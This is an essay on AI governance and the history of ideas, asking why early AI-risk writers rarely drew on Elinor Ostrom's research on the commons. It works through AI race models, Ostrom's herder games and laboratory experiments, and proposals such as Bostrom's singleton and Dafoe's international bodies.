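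People interested in the internet had their own reasons to read Ostrom. In 2007 she and Charlotte Hess published an edited book on knowledge as a commons. When she won the Nobel Prize in economics, Creative Commons' *Nobel Prize in Economics to Elinor Ostrom* (2009) noted that many scholars of shared knowledge already treated her research as the foundation of their field. Techdirt's *Three Economic Nobel Laureates In A Row Recognizing Power Of Infinite Goods*, a post about technology policy, was also written by someone who had read her before the prize.

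General neglect is therefore a better explanation for some AI writers than for others. It could easily apply to a philosopher such as Bostrom or to Yudkowsky, who had no university training. It is less convincing for Dafoe, a political scientist, or for Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who wrote the OpenAI paper with two co-authors. Yet Ostrom's absence is best established in Dafoe's text and the OpenAI paper.

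The dates also count against the explanation. Levitt was guessing what economists knew the day before the prize. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* five years after the prize, and the two governance texts came out nine and ten years after it. By then, anyone who looked up the tragedy of the commons had a good chance of finding Ostrom's name.

### Asparouhova's two guesses

Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about open-source software, asked why the prize had not changed more minds. In *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons*, she wrote that Ostrom was respected in her lifetime but that her theories "never made it into the mainstream", while fatalistic ideas such as the prisoner's dilemma remained popular. She offered two guesses as to why.

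One guess was that people don't want to hear that the answer is complicated. The prisoner's dilemma is pessimistic and leaves a lot out, but it is simple. Ostrom thought every situation depended on the people in it, so she offered a framework for studying cases and refused to reduce it to one model. This guess fits the way economists used Hardin's phrase. It doesn't explain why political scientists took up her work, since they presumably like simple answers as much as anyone. It may better explain how ideas spread between fields, where readers want something they can use without learning a new subject.

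Asparouhova's other guess was that people had not been ready for the idea that communities can govern themselves, but might be now that they were losing trust in governments and markets and becoming excited about decentralisation. If so, people in technology should have become more interested in Ostrom as this mood spread. Sustrik's 2018 essay on LessWrong fits that prediction, but the two governance texts from 2018 and 2019 do not.

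Asparouhova presented both ideas as guesses and did not test them. She described herself as evangelising for *Governing the Commons* after reading it, and thought it could help open-source projects, even though people don't use up software as they use up fish. Her case also shows how chance can matter, since a field may need only a few such readers before an idea catches on.

### The George Mason connection

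Robin Hanson may have been a reader of this kind among early writers on AI risk. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* describes him as an associate professor of economics there and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) reported that he, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the people who launched Overcoming Bias.

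Few economics departments knew Ostrom's work better than Hanson's at George Mason University. In Marginal Revolution's *Elinor Ostrom and the well-governed commons* (2009), his colleague Alex Tabarrok wrote that Ostrom and her husband, Vincent, were both "well known at GMU". Both had been presidents of the Public Choice Society, whose members use economics to study political decisions. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who founded that field, had both taught at George Mason. Tabarrok saw in the Ostroms' work Hayek's emphasis on local knowledge, which many of his colleagues valued. He summarized her message as the "opportunity of the commons", but noted that private associations had often, "but not always", avoided the tragedy of the commons.

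Another colleague, Peter Boettke, had been promoting the Ostroms for years. In an open letter for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason, he recalled a conference that he and others had organised there several years earlier to get more economists to recognise the Ostroms' work. He had also just published a book about them with Paul Dragos Aligica. Boettke said his department had embraced a research agenda that included the Ostroms alongside Hayek, Buchanan and others.

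Don Boudreaux, also at George Mason, answered Levitt on Cafe Hayek. He agreed that many economists did not know Ostrom but thought this showed how narrow the profession had become. He quoted a 1963 lecture in which Buchanan imagined a town that needed to drain a swamp to get rid of mosquitoes. No single resident would gain enough to pay for the job, so the market, narrowly defined, would fail. But the residents might work out a more complicated arrangement among themselves. Buchanan thought economists should study such arrangements, and Boudreaux thought Ostrom had done exactly that.

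Hanson had therefore probably heard of her. The writer at Time, who read the day's reactions, concluded that the George Mason economists seemed to know far more about her than any others did. But Hanson could have heard his colleagues praise her work without reading it. The connection is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky, who had left the blog he shared with Hanson for LessWrong early in 2009, months before Hanson's colleagues wrote these posts. Bostrom contributed to the same blog as Hanson but worked in Oxford, and may not have learned of her work from Hanson's department.

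Reading the George Mason posts would not have made the relevance to AI obvious either. Tabarrok mentioned water associations in Los Angeles, police departments in Indiana and irrigation in Nepal. Somin admired Ostrom but thought her solutions usually worked only in groups of up to a few thousand people and probably could not deal with global warming. Frischmann observed that many researchers and policymakers took her work to be about small communities and local resources. A writer could know Ostrom's work, accept it and still see no reason to mention it in an essay about superintelligent machines. The George Mason connection makes it less likely that one important early writer simply did not know her work, but that writer may still have seen no reason to mention it.

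### A comparison that could settle it

To test whether AI writers neglected Ostrom more than others did, a researcher could collect texts from several fields over the same years, say 2010 to 2020, and keep only those that discuss a collective-action problem. The researcher could then compare the share of texts in each field that cite Ostrom. Each field's sample should contain a similar mixture of journal articles, policy reports and blog posts.

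Writing on climate policy, cybersecurity and arms control would be useful to compare with writing on AI risk. Climate writers had the most obvious reason to cite Ostrom, since the atmosphere's capacity to absorb pollution is a common-pool resource. If they cited her far more often than AI writers did, that might only mean her theory fits climate better. Arms control is a fairer comparison for texts about rival states racing to build a dangerous technology. Cybersecurity is useful because companies and governments both have to protect networks they share.

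If AI writers cited Ostrom about as often as writers in all three fields did, general neglect of her work would be enough to explain the omission. If they cited her much less than climate writers but about as often as arms control writers, the cause would probably be related to rivalry between states. Only a rate well below all three would suggest a cause specific to AI writing.

The researcher should also count citations of Hardin, to distinguish fields that often cite Hardin but never Ostrom from fields that ignore the whole literature on the commons. The two AI governance texts ignored the whole literature, citing neither author.

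Two texts are far too few to show whether AI writers cited Ostrom less often than writers in other fields. Suppose that one in five comparable texts in other fields cited her (an invented figure). If AI writers were just as likely to cite her, the chance that two independent AI texts would both leave her out is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. For twenty texts, it is about 1 per cent, so a researcher who found twenty AI texts that all left her out could begin to rule out an equal citation rate.

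## The preference for formal models

Someone who had heard of Ostrom might still have passed over her work because it looked like the wrong kind of evidence. Her best-known book consists mostly of case studies, while several early writers on AI risk thought, with good reason, in terms of mathematical models.

Ostrom could describe how the fishers of Alanya shared their sites because they had spent more than a decade working out a system. Nobody in 2013 could do similar fieldwork on teams that were about to build a superhuman machine, because no such teams existed. A modeller doesn't need real teams, only assumptions about what the competitors want and what they can do. The same few equations can then describe companies, armies or laboratories that nobody has founded yet. Anyone who dislikes an assumption can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds. The mathematics can also produce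 results the modeller didn't expect.

Case studies can look weak next to formal models. Ostrom drew eight principles from hers, but it is hard to know what one of them, "rules that fit local conditions", would mean for a technology that isn't tied to any locality. A reader could accept all her findings about Swiss meadows and still not know how many AI developers would be too many.

### The race model

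*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

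Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and takes every precaution, giving it a score of 0.5. A rival with a capability of 1.2 that takes half the precautions scores 0.7, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. When μ is high, differences in capability are usually too large for a team to overcome by taking fewer precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

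Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All the teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning pays *s* on average and a rival's win pays *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*, and the team gains ε*se*/μ by cutting. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

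*s* = μ / (*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with μ = 1 will choose *s* = ½, so half of such races end in disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2:

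| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, except when the teams are already taking no risks or every risk. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too. But it can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

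The modellers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about anyone's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Whether the race is more dangerous when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were fairly close to total ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

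These few pages of algebra are enough to give policymakers definite suggestions, such as encouraging teams to merge, and to give critics something definite to dispute.

### What the equations leave out

The model leaves out things that Ostrom's fishers and farmers spent much of their time doing. The teams never talk to each other, and they can't make promises or change the rules of the race. Nobody checks how careful they are or punishes them for being careless.

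Armstrong and colleagues suggested in their discussion that teams might build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims, and that agreements might then let them escape the Nash equilibrium when a race was especially dangerous. They also noted that keeping capabilities secret could make trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve. But they discussed all of this only in prose. Their equations can represent better relations only by lowering *e*, as if trust simply made the teams mind losing less.

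The model's result about information is not an argument against monitoring, because the dangerous information in the model is about how capable the teams are. Users of a commons mostly watch what their neighbours do, such as whether a fisher is at the right site. The counterpart in an AI race would be an inspector who checks how carefully a team is working. The model has no role for such an inspector because it contains no agreement for a team to break and no penalty for breaking it.

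On LessWrong, in *ai arms race*, a reader asked Armstrong what he thought about adding a government regulator to the model. A simple version takes one extra term. Suppose a regulator measures each team's precautions perfectly and charges it a penalty of *f* for taking none, half of *f* for taking half of them, and so on. A team that cuts its safety by ε now loses ε/*n* + ε*f*, so with no information about capabilities the equilibrium becomes:

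*s* = (μ/*e*) × (1/*n* + *f*)

In the worst row of the table, with five bitter enemies and μ = 2, a penalty of 0.3 raises safety from 0.4 to 1 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to zero. This calculation assumes an unrealistically good regulator that never makes a mistake, costs nothing to run, and can't be bribed or ignored by the teams. Still, it shows that Armstrong and colleagues could have included sanctions in a formal model. They left them out because they wanted to know what happens without them.

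The 2013 report has seven references: six about AI and Bostrom's paper on information that is dangerous to know. None is by Ostrom or Hardin, and none is a work of game theory. The authors seem to have built the model themselves from standard parts, so they did not choose a formal literature on shared resources over an informal one.

### Ostrom's herders

Ostrom's own use of formal models also weakens the explanation. In *Reflections on the commons*, the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, she described herself as "a theorist, and at times a modeler", and she made much of her case against Hardin with a series of small games.

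Two herders share a meadow. Each can hold back, by grazing half the number of animals that the meadow can feed, or overgraze. The table shows what one herder earns:

| | The other holds back | The other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 10 | −1 |
| He overgrazes | 11 | 0 |

Hardin's tragedy of the commons can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma between two herders. Each herder earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

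Now a government agency charges a 2-unit fine for overgrazing. If it catches every offender and never fines an innocent herder, a herder whose neighbor holds back gets 9 from overgrazing, down from 11, and 10 from holding back. Both herders therefore hold back. Ostrom pointed out that people who recommend central control usually have this game in mind, and that it leaves out the agency's costs.

Real inspectors make mistakes. Suppose the agency catches an offender 70 per cent of the time and wrongly fines an innocent herder 30 per cent of the time. If the other herder holds back, a herder earns an average of 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 by holding back and 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6 by overgrazing. If the other herder overgrazes, the averages are −1.6 and −1.4. Overgrazing is again the better choice in both cases, so both herders overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than the zero they would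 have earned with no agency.

The exact condition is easy to find. Call the fine *F*, the chance of catching an offender *y* and the chance of fining an innocent herder *x*. Holding back is better when

10 − *Fx* > 11 − *Fy*, or *F*(*y* − *x*) > 1.

The same condition applies if the other herder overgrazes. The fine times the difference between the rates at which the agency fines guilty and innocent herders must exceed the one unit that a herder gains by overgrazing. With a fine of 2, the rates must differ by more than 0.5. If the agency is equally accurate about the guilty and the innocent, it has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, which is the threshold Ostrom gave.

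The condition can also be met by raising the fine, an option she did not pursue in the chapter. If an agency that is right 70 per cent of the time raised the fine to 3, holding back would pay 9.1 and overgrazing 8.9. The herders would hold back, although each would lose 0.9 on average to undeserved fines. No fine is large enough if the agency can't tell the guilty from the innocent at all, because *y* − *x* is zero.

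In the game, a large fine makes up for poor information, which does not fit the small fines that Ostrom found in her cases. Those fines made sense among users who would deal with each other for years, whereas the herders in the game play only once. Her formal work is therefore a poor summary of her findings. But it gives a precise reason to doubt that an outside authority will always improve matters, and a reader who likes equations can check it quickly.

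### Hiring an enforcer

In Ostrom's next game, the herders can also negotiate a contract before they put any animals on the meadow. The contract sets how many animals each may graze and how they will share the cost of enforcement, and it takes effect only if both agree. An outsider then enforces only what they agreed to.

Each herder would reject a contract that favoured the other, so they can only agree to share the grazing and the costs equally. Each then earns 10 minus half the enforcer's fee. If they fail to agree, they overgraze and earn nothing, so they will sign as long as half the fee is less than 10. If the fee is 4, for example, each earns 8.

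The herders have several advantages over a distant agency. They use the same meadow every year and know roughly how many animals it can feed. If one of them proposes a contract based on bad figures, the other can refuse it and be no worse off. They have their own reasons to watch each other and report cheating, whereas an agency has to hire inspectors and make sure they do their jobs. If several enforcers offer their services, the herders can pick the cheapest.

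Ostrom thought this was more plausible than it might sound. Businesses often pay private arbitrators to settle disputes because courts cost more, and professional sports leagues hire people to enforce their rules. Yet she wrote that policy analysts and formal theorists had "almost totally ignored" the option.

The comparison between the two games is not entirely fair, because Ostrom gave the government agency an error rate of 30 per cent and the herders an enforcer who never fails. An enforcer who made as many mistakes as the agency might also leave the herders worse off than their contract promised. She acknowledged that the herders could misjudge the meadow, their monitoring could break down and the enforcer might not do what he had promised. She presented the contract as one solution among many and used it mainly to show that the standard remedies were incomplete.

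She also gave a reason why people leave it out. An observer who sees no government agency may assume that there are no rules, and so mistake a contract game for Hardin's tragedy. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India made this mistake when they took over forests that villagers had regulated themselves, sometimes for generations. In some of these countries the governments then hired too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes. Nationalising these regulated commons turned them into open-access forests.

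### Testing the games on people

In these games, Ostrom assumed that a promise has no effect unless somebody enforces it. This is the usual assumption in game theory, which calls unenforceable promises "cheap talk". She tested it in the laboratory with Walker and Gardner, two economists at Indiana, in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. The researchers tried promises alone, penalties alone, and both together.

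Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, described the design and results of this research. Eight people sat at computers and received either 10 or 25 tokens in each round. They could put each token into a safe activity with a fixed return, like working for a wage, or into a shared resource. The shared resource paid well at first, but returns fell as the group put more into it, as they do in a fishery when more boats arrive. The experimenters paid people in cash according to what they had earned, usually $15 to $25 for a session of about an hour.

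The group did best if it put a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. In the Nash equilibrium, each of the eight people puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets only 39 per cent of the best possible yield. At 72 tokens, the shared resource returns no more than the safe activity. A group with 10 tokens each has 80 and can only just pass that point, but a group with 25 each has 200 and can do far more damage. Ostrom compared the first group to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and the second to farmers with chainsaws.

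The experimenters then changed what people could do. Some groups could talk face to face once, and others could talk before every round. Afterwards each person still chose privately, and nobody enforced what they had agreed. In other sessions, people could see what every numbered participant had put in and could pay a fee to fine any of them. These are the average results for groups with 25 tokens each:

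| What people could do | Share of best possible yield | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | no fines |
| Fines imposed by the experimenters, no talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | no fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | no fines |
| Talk once, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

People who couldn't talk behaved about as badly as Hardin would have expected, and in the table they did worse than the Nash equilibrium. Talking helped a great deal, even though promises were unenforceable. When each person had 10 tokens, groups that could talk before every round got 99 per cent of the best possible yield, while groups that couldn't talk got 34 per cent.

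To test whether the groups simply needed to work out that 36 was the right number, another researcher, Moir, told people the best joint strategy. They changed their behaviour in the next round, then went back to taking as much as before. Ostrom thought that talking also let people make an agreement, see that most others were keeping it, and complain to the whole group when somebody wasn't.

Fines did almost no good when people couldn't talk. People fined each other more than the theory predicted, apparently because they enjoyed punishing anyone they suspected of taking too much, and the fees and fines added up to more than the gain in yield. Groups that talked and then voted for fines hardly needed them, breaking their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for groups that talked once and had no fines.

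The last row of the table covers the groups that voted to adopt fines. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so we can't tell from the figure how much difference the vote itself made. The earlier rows are better evidence because the experimenters decided which groups could talk. But all the groups were small, and their members had equal resources, knew exactly how the game worked and had little money at stake. Ostrom likened the no-communication sessions to large, unorganised groups exploiting an international commons.

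Even so, this is formal research. The researchers wrote down a game, solved it, tested the solution and reported where it failed. *Rules, games, and common-pool resources* (Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, 1994) is a whole book of such work, and it presents the theory before the experiments. *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (Walker and Gardner, 1992) studies a shared resource that its users could destroy altogether. Ostrom and Weissing modelled farmers who guard an irrigation canal. They found several possible equilibria, including some in which guarding does no good. Guards could limit theft only if they gained enough from catching a thief to make up for the effort of watching.

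### The choice of model

In 2013, anyone at the Future of Humanity Institute who wanted a mathematical treatment of shared resources could have found one in a 1992 article by Ostrom. Its language would have been familiar. The article cites John Nash, for whom the Nash equilibrium is named, and the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

Armstrong and colleagues fixed the rules of the race and varied the number of teams, their enmity and their information, whereas Ostrom was mainly interested in what happens when people can change the rules. In her second chapter, she objected to the presumption that every collective-action problem is a prisoner's dilemma and that "a single level of analysis is sufficient". Herders play one game when they each decide how many cattle to graze, and another when they meet to set limits on grazing. The result of the second game changes the payoffs in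 the first. A race model with only one level leaves out this possibility, so it will predict a race even if its algebra is correct.

Later modellers have added some of the missing parts. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts, who study how cooperation evolves, have modelled AI races with rewards for careful developers and penalties for careless ones. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have looked at how information about rivals affects the risks that competitors take. Game theorists have a large literature of their own on punishment and information, so modellers could always have added these things without reading Ostrom.

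A preference for formal models also doesn't explain well the texts where Ostrom's absence is clearest. Dafoe used little mathematics. Both he and Askell and colleagues relied partly on case studies, which a strict formalist would distrust, but they took their cases from other fields.

The prisoner's dilemma may have been attractive in itself. Ostrom noted that scholars had written more than 2,000 papers about it by the mid-1970s, and she quoted the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who thought it fascinated people because it seems to show that rational creatures can't cooperate. People who write about rationality would naturally find that paradox interesting, and there is nothing like it in groundwater law.

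A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. AI researchers may have been willing to use research on the commons when they recognised it as game theory, without knowing that Ostrom had written any. She is best known for *Governing the Commons*, and a reader on LessWrong could fairly remark that the book contains few numbers. Someone who knew her as a collector of case studies would have had no reason to look for her games or experiments. Askell and colleagues cited Seabright's article on the commons for its point about repeated games, which fits this explanation, although it is only a single footnote.

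## Distrust of local and informal institutions

Several early writers on AI risk thought that only a very powerful coordinator could keep a dangerous technology under control. Anyone who believed this could have accepted all of Ostrom's findings on fishers and farmers and still seen no use for a theory of many small institutions. Passages in Bostrom, Alexander and Dafoe support this explanation, though all three also wrote things that don't fit it.

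### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom calls such a coordinator a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order. A world government, a dictator or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, as long as nobody could overthrow it and it could solve every major coordination problem. Suppose ten countries would all be safer without a certain weapon, but each expects some other country to build it. A singleton could forbid the weapon everywhere and enforce the ban, so no country would have to rely on another's promise.

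Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a strong set of global norms could count as a singleton if it included effective ways to enforce itself. A singleton is therefore less opposed than it looks to a polycentric system, in which no centre of decision controls all the others. Ostrom's irrigators had rules with effective enforcement for their own canals, but Bostrom needed rules that covered the whole planet and bound everybody. Nothing Ostrom studied came close to that.

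*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explains why the world might need so much control. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example is a nuclear weapon that anybody could make at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity.

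Bostrom thought that civilisation in its "semi-anarchic default condition" would probably not survive such an invention. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* asks how much control people should want over the future, summarises this as a condition in which police can't prevent crime with anything like perfect reliability and no global authority can solve the coordination problems between states. People's motives in this condition also vary widely, with many people largely selfish and a few willing to kill everyone if they could.

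Bostrom considered two main ways out, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. The policing would stop individuals and small groups before they acted. In the most extreme version he imagined, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers review footage that software flags as suspicious. Global governance would deal with states, which might otherwise race to build a weapon that favours whoever strikes first. Bostrom did not recommend setting up this surveillance, and he recognised that a tyrant could use it. He argued that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for such powers, which people have to weigh against the dangers.

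### Alexander's gardener

Alexander reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Meditations on Moloch*. He saw a trade-off between tyranny and discoordination, which he called a really hard problem. A ruler who can see the whole system can coordinate everything, but he may turn out to be another Stalin. People who are free of all central authority are stuck in "every stupid multipolar trap Moloch can devise".

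Alexander knew there were alternatives to a ruler. His essay lists social codes, gentlemen's agreements, guilds, friendships and religions among the institutions that keep people out of traps by changing their incentives, and it mentions students who shun a classmate for cheating. But the people who run these institutions also compete for jobs and status, so he thought the institutions could fall into traps of their own. He also worried that a community might ban dangerous research and control competition among its members, and then be destroyed by a foreign army, disease or economic rival.

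Alexander expected technology to make matters worse. He argued that competition hasn't yet destroyed everything people value, partly because there is wealth to spare and partly because companies have to please their customers and workers. If robots replaced the workers, companies would no longer need to please them. A superintelligence would hold most of the power, so people could not restrain it by coordinating among themselves.

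His answer was to make sure the superintelligence was benevolent. To stop competition from eroding human values, he wrote, people had to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". Carlsmith reads this as choosing a singleton despite a substantial risk of getting Stalin. He thinks Yudkowsky often seems to accept the same risk, because Yudkowsky believes somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world.

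Alexander seems to have liked small communities, although his gardener of the universe appears to leave them little to do. In another essay from the same summer, he imagined an "Archipelago" of many small communities, each with its own laws. A limited central government would keep them from attacking or polluting each other and make sure that anyone could leave. This is similar to Ostrom's eighth principle, in which small groups handle small problems and larger bodies handle larger ones. Alexander wanted a powerful body at the top because he expected smaller ones to lose without it.

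### Dafoe's four international bodies

Dafoe was more cautious about central power. He treated norms as the loosest way for countries to deal with a shared danger, followed by agreements, treaties and permanent institutions. A norm in this sense is a rough understanding of what is unacceptable and how others will respond to it. Norms can arise without explicit consent, so they are easier to get than treaties. But he wrote that implicit norms "tend to be crude", are often inadequate and may even be misdirected.

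He then described four kinds of international body that might prevent or end an AI race, each more powerful than the one before:

1. A standards agency would set safety standards, so that everybody knew what counted as compliance.
2. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also check whether countries were complying, and would authorise other countries to punish those that weren't.
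3. A stronger body would have enough power to enforce cooperation itself.
4. A body like the Atomic Development Authority, which American officials proposed in 1946, would control the dangerous technology. It would have a monopoly on strategically important AI and would be largely outside the control of the great powers.

Dafoe thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He asked whether great powers would ever give up enough authority to the others, and how anyone could build a world body that would not become totalitarian.

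The list is the best evidence in Dafoe's agenda for this explanation, since each step on it puts more power in one place and AI developers run none of the four bodies. But he also put lasting totalitarianism first among the four AI catastrophes he feared, and he wanted to find the arrangements that would infringe least on people's freedom. He thought safety might require concentrated authority, or might be achieved by "a cooperating multipolar world", in which several powers work together and none is in charge of the rest.

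Dafoe's complaint about norms also does not apply to most of what Ostrom studied, because he was writing about implicit understandings between states. The rules for sharing fishing sites at Alanya, for example, were explicit and exact, and were informal only in that the fishers had made them themselves.

### The case against relying on norms

A person can admire norms and still think they will fail when somebody has a lot to gain by breaking them. Suppose the worst thing a profession can do to a member is end her career, which would cost her $5 million, and her colleagues have a 50% chance of catching her if she breaks the rules. Her expected loss is then $2.5 million, which is enough to stop her from breaking them for $1 million but not for $100 million. A government can respond to a larger temptation with a larger penalty, such as prison, but the profession can do nothing worse than expel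 her.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give the fullest version of this argument for AI. They classify ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and whether the rules apply to its development, spread or use. In "subnational" governance, companies, non-profits and professional bodies enforce the rules. They argue that norms work well when people mainly need to know which rule everyone else will follow, as with a common standard for testing products. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so someone has to provide explicit rewards and punishments.

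Some writers on AI risk take the successes of governance below the national level seriously. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish an idea for a plutonium bomb. In 1975 biologists who had paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed on safety measures that let the research resume and shaped later standards in their field. More recently, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that could have improved the targeting of drone strikes, and the company let the project lapse.

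But the Asilomar scientists could only reward and punish each other professionally. They had no power over anyone who worked outside their circles or wanted something other than their approval, and their rules did not prevent a later scientist from editing the genes of babies. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risks.

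National loyalty can also overwhelm a professional norm. On May Day 1914, workers in Vienna marched for peace, bread and freedom. Three months later, many of them marched again, calling for the death of the Serbs. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that AI researchers would likewise side with their own countries if international tensions rose. They conclude that subnational governance will be too weak if AI could make its first developer extremely rich or shift the balance of power between states.

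Ostrom does not appear in their article or its reference list. The article came out six years after Dafoe's agenda, so it isn't evidence of what earlier writers had in mind, but those writers could have accepted most of its reasoning.

The article also gives reasons to doubt the alternatives. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers agreed to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but by then they had nuclear weapons, and British analysts had thought germ warfare would add almost nothing to deterrence. The ban had no provisions for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. An international monopoly on AI would need less intrusive inspections, but one state might capture the monopoly, or the monopoly might seize power for itself.

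The article returns to norms at the end. Few countries have built nuclear weapons even though doing so has become easier, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute much of this restraint to international norms. They doubt that norms can limit powerful AI in its early days but expect them to help stabilise and refine whatever system of control emerges over the following decades.

Their argument challenges Ostrom's work less than it may seem to. Subnational governance, as they describe it, relies on the approval and disapproval of colleagues, and Ostrom would readily have accepted that disapproval alone is often too weak. Many of the resource users she studied could also fine each other, and a court judgment backed the agreement among water pumpers in the Raymond Basin.

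### Companies that restrain themselves

Askell and colleagues had more hope for cooperation between competitors. But they thought the usual pressures on companies to make safe products were weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is and because it may harm people who never bought it. Without regulation or liability, a company might find that safeguards against misuse cost it more than they were worth. Microsoft itself had called for regulation of facial recognition.

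For most of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit. They called this a kind of worst case, since the people who own, run and work for these companies also care about what their products do to others. They warned that treating companies as driven by profit "can be self-fulfilling", because a company that expects all its rivals to cut corners has less reason to be careful itself.

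They suggested that companies could correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and give each other stronger reasons to follow safety standards. None of this requires a world authority. But they also expected companies to need outside help, and a government agency backed the nuclear industry's institute, their example of successful self-regulation.

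Their paper seriously weakens the explanation, because they looked to competitors to solve much of the problem themselves and still didn't use Ostrom's research.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's essay includes a commons problem in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they earn nothing. If all the farms use filters, which cost $300 a month each, every farm earns $700. But an owner who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699, and eventually everyone disconnects.

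A blogger who answered Alexander point by point thought stories like this assume too much selfishness, and that people would escape many of the traps if they were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. He applied this to another of Alexander's examples, a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. He pointed out that these people would still have families. They would complain over dinner, find that nobody there wanted to kill them for it, and then start talking to their friends.

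A little kindness is less effective on the lake. The owner who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs 999 neighbours $1 each. If he values a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents, their losses matter to him only as much as losing about $50 himself, so he disconnects. He would have to value it at about 30 cents to leave the filter on. If the gain were ten times larger and the harm stayed the same, he would have to value their money almost three times as much as his own.

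The blogger proposed a contract that would bind the owners only if all of them signed it. A court would fine anyone who disconnected afterwards, so this solution didn't rely on kindness either. Each owner would then choose between $700 with the contract and nothing without it. Ostrom's two herders escape their dilemma in much the same way. The blogger saw that one owner might refuse to sign unless the others paid him, and thought that courts would have to decide whether that owner had a right to pollute. None of the blogger's 36 references is to Ostrom, although he wanted people to treat lakes and rivers as the common property of their users, and preferred many centres of government and some altruism to Alexander's benevolent superintelligence.

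He argued that people had been escaping traps throughout history and would probably go on doing so. But he made an exception for advanced AI, the problem that worried Alexander most. Although he defended voluntary cooperation, he wasn't sure it could handle this problem, and he offered no solution to a hostile superintelligence or to competition between simulated human minds that could copy themselves.

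### Rationalist reviews of books on informal order

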